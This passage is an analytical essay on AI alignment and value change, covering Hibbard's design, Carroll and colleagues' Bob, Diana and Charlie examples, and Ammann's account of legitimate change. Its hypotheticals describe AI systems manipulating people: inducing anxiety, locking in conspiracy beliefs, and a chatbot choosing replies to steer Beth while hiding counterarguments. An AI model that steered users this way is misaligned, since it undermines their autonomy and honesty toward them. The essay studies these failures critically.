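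A system that serves earlier values may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that judges by his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, and his later self scores every day at −10. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so the AI makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as his earlier self wanted, but he now worries, wants more, and rates the result at −5.

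Hibbard (2015) had already proposed judging the future by people's present values in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first posted online in 2014. In 2001 he had suggested rewarding AI for signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, but he later recognized that such an AI might alter people so that they showed more of these signs. In the book's design, the AI learns a model of each person alive today. It shows each model a simulation of a possible future, gets a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. Neither changing people nor creating new people who are easy to please can raise the average, because the scores come only from the models of present people.

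Hibbard also anticipated the lock-in. He asked whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concluded that the AI must relearn people's values periodically. The relearning is part of the AI's definition, so the AI does not use its current values to decide whether to relearn.

This removes one motive for changing people, but the system still adopts changes that others cause. Suppose a campaign converts Bob the night before the system relearns his values. The system then scores a day of theories at 100 and a day without them at −100, so it keeps him converted. Under his old values, it would have shown him nothing and he would have recovered the next day. Relearning again won't help, because Bob will confirm each time that this is what he wants. Hibbard also acknowledged the conflict between current and future values that Armstrong described,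 and proposed a more elaborate design to deal with it, in which the agent models itself.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them, even for the times when she is tired and would object. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energized Diana scores them at 100 and −100.

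Any objective that sees only these numbers must treat the two cases alike. Present and final values get Diana off the couch and turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial and uninfluenced values protect Bob and leave Diana where she is. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, and no rule of this kind can do both. (Some would leave Diana alone too, out of respect for her wishes at the time.)

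One objection is that the model is incomplete, and that the rewards should include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but think it would be very hard to elicit all of it from people. A designer can choose a separate rule for each toy example, but nobody can write a rule for every case in a social media feed, which influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

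Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only when every version of the person would accept it. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing. The system then chooses one of these policies such that no other in the set scores higher on one of those reward functions without scoring lower on another. For Bob and Diana, only inaction qualifies. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only option, and suggest that the developer should then ask whether to build the system at all.

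The rule can also be too permissive, because it compares outcomes and ignores how the AI brought them about. It allows the AI to make Charlie anxious, because every version of him would rather drink two units than one. His anxiety never counts against the plan, since each version of Charlie judges both outcomes with his own level of anxiety, which is therefore the same on both sides of the comparison.

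### Which changes are legitimate?

Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite on this question, starts from the process by which values change. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* derives two requirements from this: AI systems must not cause illegitimate changes of value, and they must not prevent legitimate ones. A learner that discounted every judgment following a message would fail the second requirement.

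For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about. Whether the new values are good is a confusing question, because the change also replaces the standard the person would use to answer it. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches what a recommender system suggests and becomes obsessed. Ammann distinguishes Daniel from Elsa by how much each directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley falls somewhere in between. Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

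A harder test involves two people who reach the same view by similar-looking routes. Suppose Ana and Beth both once thought they owed nothing to strangers abroad, and both now believe they should give away a tenth of their income. Ana worked through the best arguments on each side. Beth discussed the question with a chatbot that, like the attacker Christiano imagined, sent whichever of several natural replies was predicted to move her furthest toward giving, and she never heard the best counterarguments to those replies.

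Ana easily passes Ammann's test. Beth's case is less clear and looks most like Finley's. She joined the conversation freely and could have left at any point, but she could hardly correct the process without knowing that it was aimed at a particular outcome. The criterion doesn't settle whether she passes, but it does show that we should ask whether she knew how the chatbot was choosing its replies and could have made it argue the other side.

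A commenter on Ammann's work considered calling a change illegitimate if something physically rearranges a person's brain, or if a molecule enters the brain and triggers its reward centres. Ana's and Beth's changes both pass this test, since they encountered only words. The commenter soon saw that antidepressants fail it, although many people take them willingly and benefit, and turned to whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand. For Ana and Beth, that depends on what they were asked to approve. Both might have refused to start giving away a tenth of their income but agreed to follow the better arguments, and only Ana's values changed in that way.

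Advance approval can fail when values change in small steps. The commenter's example was a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next more acceptable, so a person could approve every step toward a character that would have appalled her at the start.

Another commenter wanted to separate legitimate changes from acceptable ones. A person crossing a hanging bridge may be unable to stop halfway without danger, yet be glad to have crossed. Similarly, a change that a person could not have halted might still be acceptable if they would endorse it both now and after learning and reflecting much more. By this standard, Beth's conversion is acceptable if and only if good reflection would have led her to give the money anyway. The verdict then depends on whether the moral view is right, and nobody can compute it, for the same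 reason that nobody can compute Christiano's X. Ammann was unsure that each person has a single idealized self to consult. Ammann also accepted that insisting on legitimacy would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

Carroll and colleagues' rule rules out both conversions. Before they changed, Ana and Beth would each have wanted to keep the money, so not every version of either woman prefers the change. The rule protects Beth from the chatbot, but it would also forbid an AI from showing Ana the arguments if the AI expected them to convince her.

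The pattern of a person's judgments over time does not distinguish them either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral judgments seemed to change for different reasons, and that AI models performed much better for some groups of participants than for others. It suggests reweighting a person's judgments when her preferences have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when her answers fluctuate. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing what caused the change. Ana's and Beth's answers would both show a steady, lasting shift, so a learner that saw only the answers would accept both.

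Beth's case differs from Ana's because the chatbot chose its messages to serve its goal. With the opposite goal, it would have picked other replies, and she might now be more convinced than ever that she owed strangers nothing. Ana's view depends much less on what anyone wanted her to think. A comparison like the one between the Harris and Trump chatbots could reveal this dependence on the chatbot's goal, but not how much the goal contributed to Beth's own conversion.

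It also wouldn't settle what an AI should do for Beth now. She sincerely wants to give the money away. Refusing to help her would overrule an adult about her own income, but helping would complete what the chatbot set out to do. An AI built to Hibbard's design would never have had a reason to instil her new values itself, but it would serve them once it had relearned them. If someone else owns the chatbot, he still gets the result he wanted.
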